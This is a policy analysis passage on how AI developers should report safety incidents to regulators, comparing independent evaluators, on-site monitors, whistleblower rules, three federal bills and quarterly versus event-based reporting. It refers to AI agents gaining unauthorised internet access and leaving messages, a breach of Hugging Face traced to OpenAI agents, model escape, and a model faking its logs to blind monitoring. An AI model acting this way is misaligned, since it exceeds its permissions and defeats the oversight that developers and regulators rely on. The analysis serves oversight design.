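Anthropic has proposed a narrower duty of this kind. Its draft federal bill would require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If the evaluators' duty uses the same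 threshold, they would rarely have to report behaviour like that in the Hugging Face breach. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress.

Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator that hopes to keep the contract next year would still be under pressure to produce one.

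A regulator could choose the evaluator and charge the company, or the government could do the evaluation itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, favours a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition might help verifiers keep up with the technology. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could have a perfect record for years.

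In September, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying private verifiers, and his order requires the state to publish the application criteria by 1 May 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Developers will therefore probably have to choose auditors before California has certified any.

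### Evaluators on site and protected staff

An auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a short-lived problem, such as the messages OpenAI's agents left in May, but someone who works in the building might hear about it the same week. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Newsom's order also asks for advice on placing verifiers inside large developers' laboratories.

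Managers can leave an on-site evaluator out of meetings, so evaluators would need their own access to logs and a direct way to contact the regulator. An evaluator who works beside the same engineers for years may also come to share their assumptions, which regular rotation would help prevent.

Employees already work inside the company, and many understand its systems better than any outside inspector. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their employer to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. This would cover a safety researcher who told the Attorney General that the company had failed to file a required report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share those complaints with their officers and directors at least quarterly, which makes it harder for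 a middle manager to suppress one.

The penalty for retaliation is weak. LawAI puts it at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who maintains training systems might be the first to notice an escape but not qualify, because they have no formal responsibility for safety.

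Employees also have to interpret the reporting threshold. If a breach is not legally reportable, a company that keeps quiet has not broken the reporting rule, so to be protected, a worried employee must show reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public. A clear list of reportable events would therefore protect staff as well as inform the state. But these protections don't help if nobody recognises the danger, as may have happened at OpenAI in May.

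### Three bills for a federal regulator

The federal government has more experience than the states with secret intelligence and cyberattacks, and it can set one rule for the whole country. Arnold and Llerena expect it to take the lead when AI raises serious national security concerns, as it did after Anthropic announced Mythos. So far it has led mainly through executive action, using secret criteria. A statute could create a public procedure and a regulator that has to follow it.

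Members of Congress had put forward three major bills by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| Bill | Who evaluates the models | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards |
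| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Whether a model meets federal standards, and whether to block its release |

These powers concern whether a model may go ahead, not which incidents its developer must report. Hashim and colleagues do not compare the bills' reporting triggers. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, shows how a federal trigger could differ from California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developer. The draft also exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

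Removing the harm requirement would make a breach like OpenAI's much easier to cover, because officials could treat it as a loss of control even though nobody was hurt. If the rules omitted deception, a developer might not have to report a model that faked its logs but stayed inside its test environment, even though the faked logs could be the first sign that the developer's monitoring had stopped working.

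A separate House bill from June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS' *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A rule like that could cover the Astra finding, which would fall outside an incident definition.

The main objection to the earlier federal proposals was that they would override state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state law. According to Policy Gradients, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would still have overridden new state laws on incident reporting, audits and risk disclosure. If Congress had then chosen too narrow a trigger for reporting, no state could have tried a broader one.

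The three current bills address this objection by leaving stronger state laws in place. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked for this in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The groups also wanted the government to set binding safety standards, arguing that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

The bills also differ in how well they would cover models that stay inside a company. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would not have applied to the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach, which was never meant for release. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well, so they would be more likely to learn about such a model. They might still miss an escape during training, before the model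 is deployed.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, or in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost as soon as the Act passed, but that power is of little use if nobody has told the Secretary about the emergency. The reporting duty should therefore start at the same time as the emergency power.

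A federal regulator would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test models before release is limited by the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. With too few evaluators, the centre would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

Making one agency, state or federal, the only recipient would be risky. An agency can misread a report, lack the staff to investigate it or have political reasons to ignore it. Arnold and Llerena want wider sharing and criticise state laws that restrict what officials can pass on from companies' assessments of internal use. They also note that the EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that sign suitable agreements. With wider sharing, a report could reach someone able to act on it even if the first recipient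 did nothing.

### Fixed dates or individual events

SB 53 requires incident reports after an event and summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena think regular reports will become more attractive as attention moves from public releases to models inside companies. They cite METR's argument that a fixed schedule saves time and avoids the incentive to rush assessments before a release.

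A schedule might also reduce companies' incentive to avoid looking for problems. Under an incident rule, a company that never checks its logs has nothing to report and can appear to have a good safety record. A schedule requires it to file every quarter, and officials can ask how it reached its conclusions.

But developers still have an incentive to search very little. They would rather report no incidents than four escapes, and searching less is the easiest way to do that honestly. Scheduled reports therefore also need the minimum requirements for risk assessments that Arnold and Llerena recommend.

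Suppose a developer's models complete 200,000 test runs in a quarter, and four of those runs involve unauthorised access to an outside system. If staff review a random 2 percent of the runs, they have about an 8 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. If they review a random half, the chance rises to 94 percent. Both figures are correct only if staff recognise an incident when they see it. A report of "no incidents" therefore means little unless the developer also states how many runs it checked and how it chose them.

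The main weakness of reporting on a schedule is delay. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. A report covering July to September would have arrived after OpenAI released the more capable Astra on 3 September.

Scheduled reporting could have worked better for the earlier warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. Nobody treated this as a serious incident at the time, so an incident rule might have produced no report. If companies had to list every unauthorised connection on a quarterly form, officials could have learned of it on 30 June, nine days before the attack began. But if the company had 30 days after the quarter ended to file, the form would not have been due until 30 July, after the attack.

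Arnold and Llerena suggest a compromise for cases where a full report would distract staff from containing the problem. The developer would first send a simple notice, then a thorough account once the event is over or officials ask for it. As a check, the developer could also file a quarterly report listing every notice it had sent, the doubtful events it had decided not to report and the share of its activity it had searched. An auditor could compare that list with the logs and challenge a specific decision if the developer had left something out.
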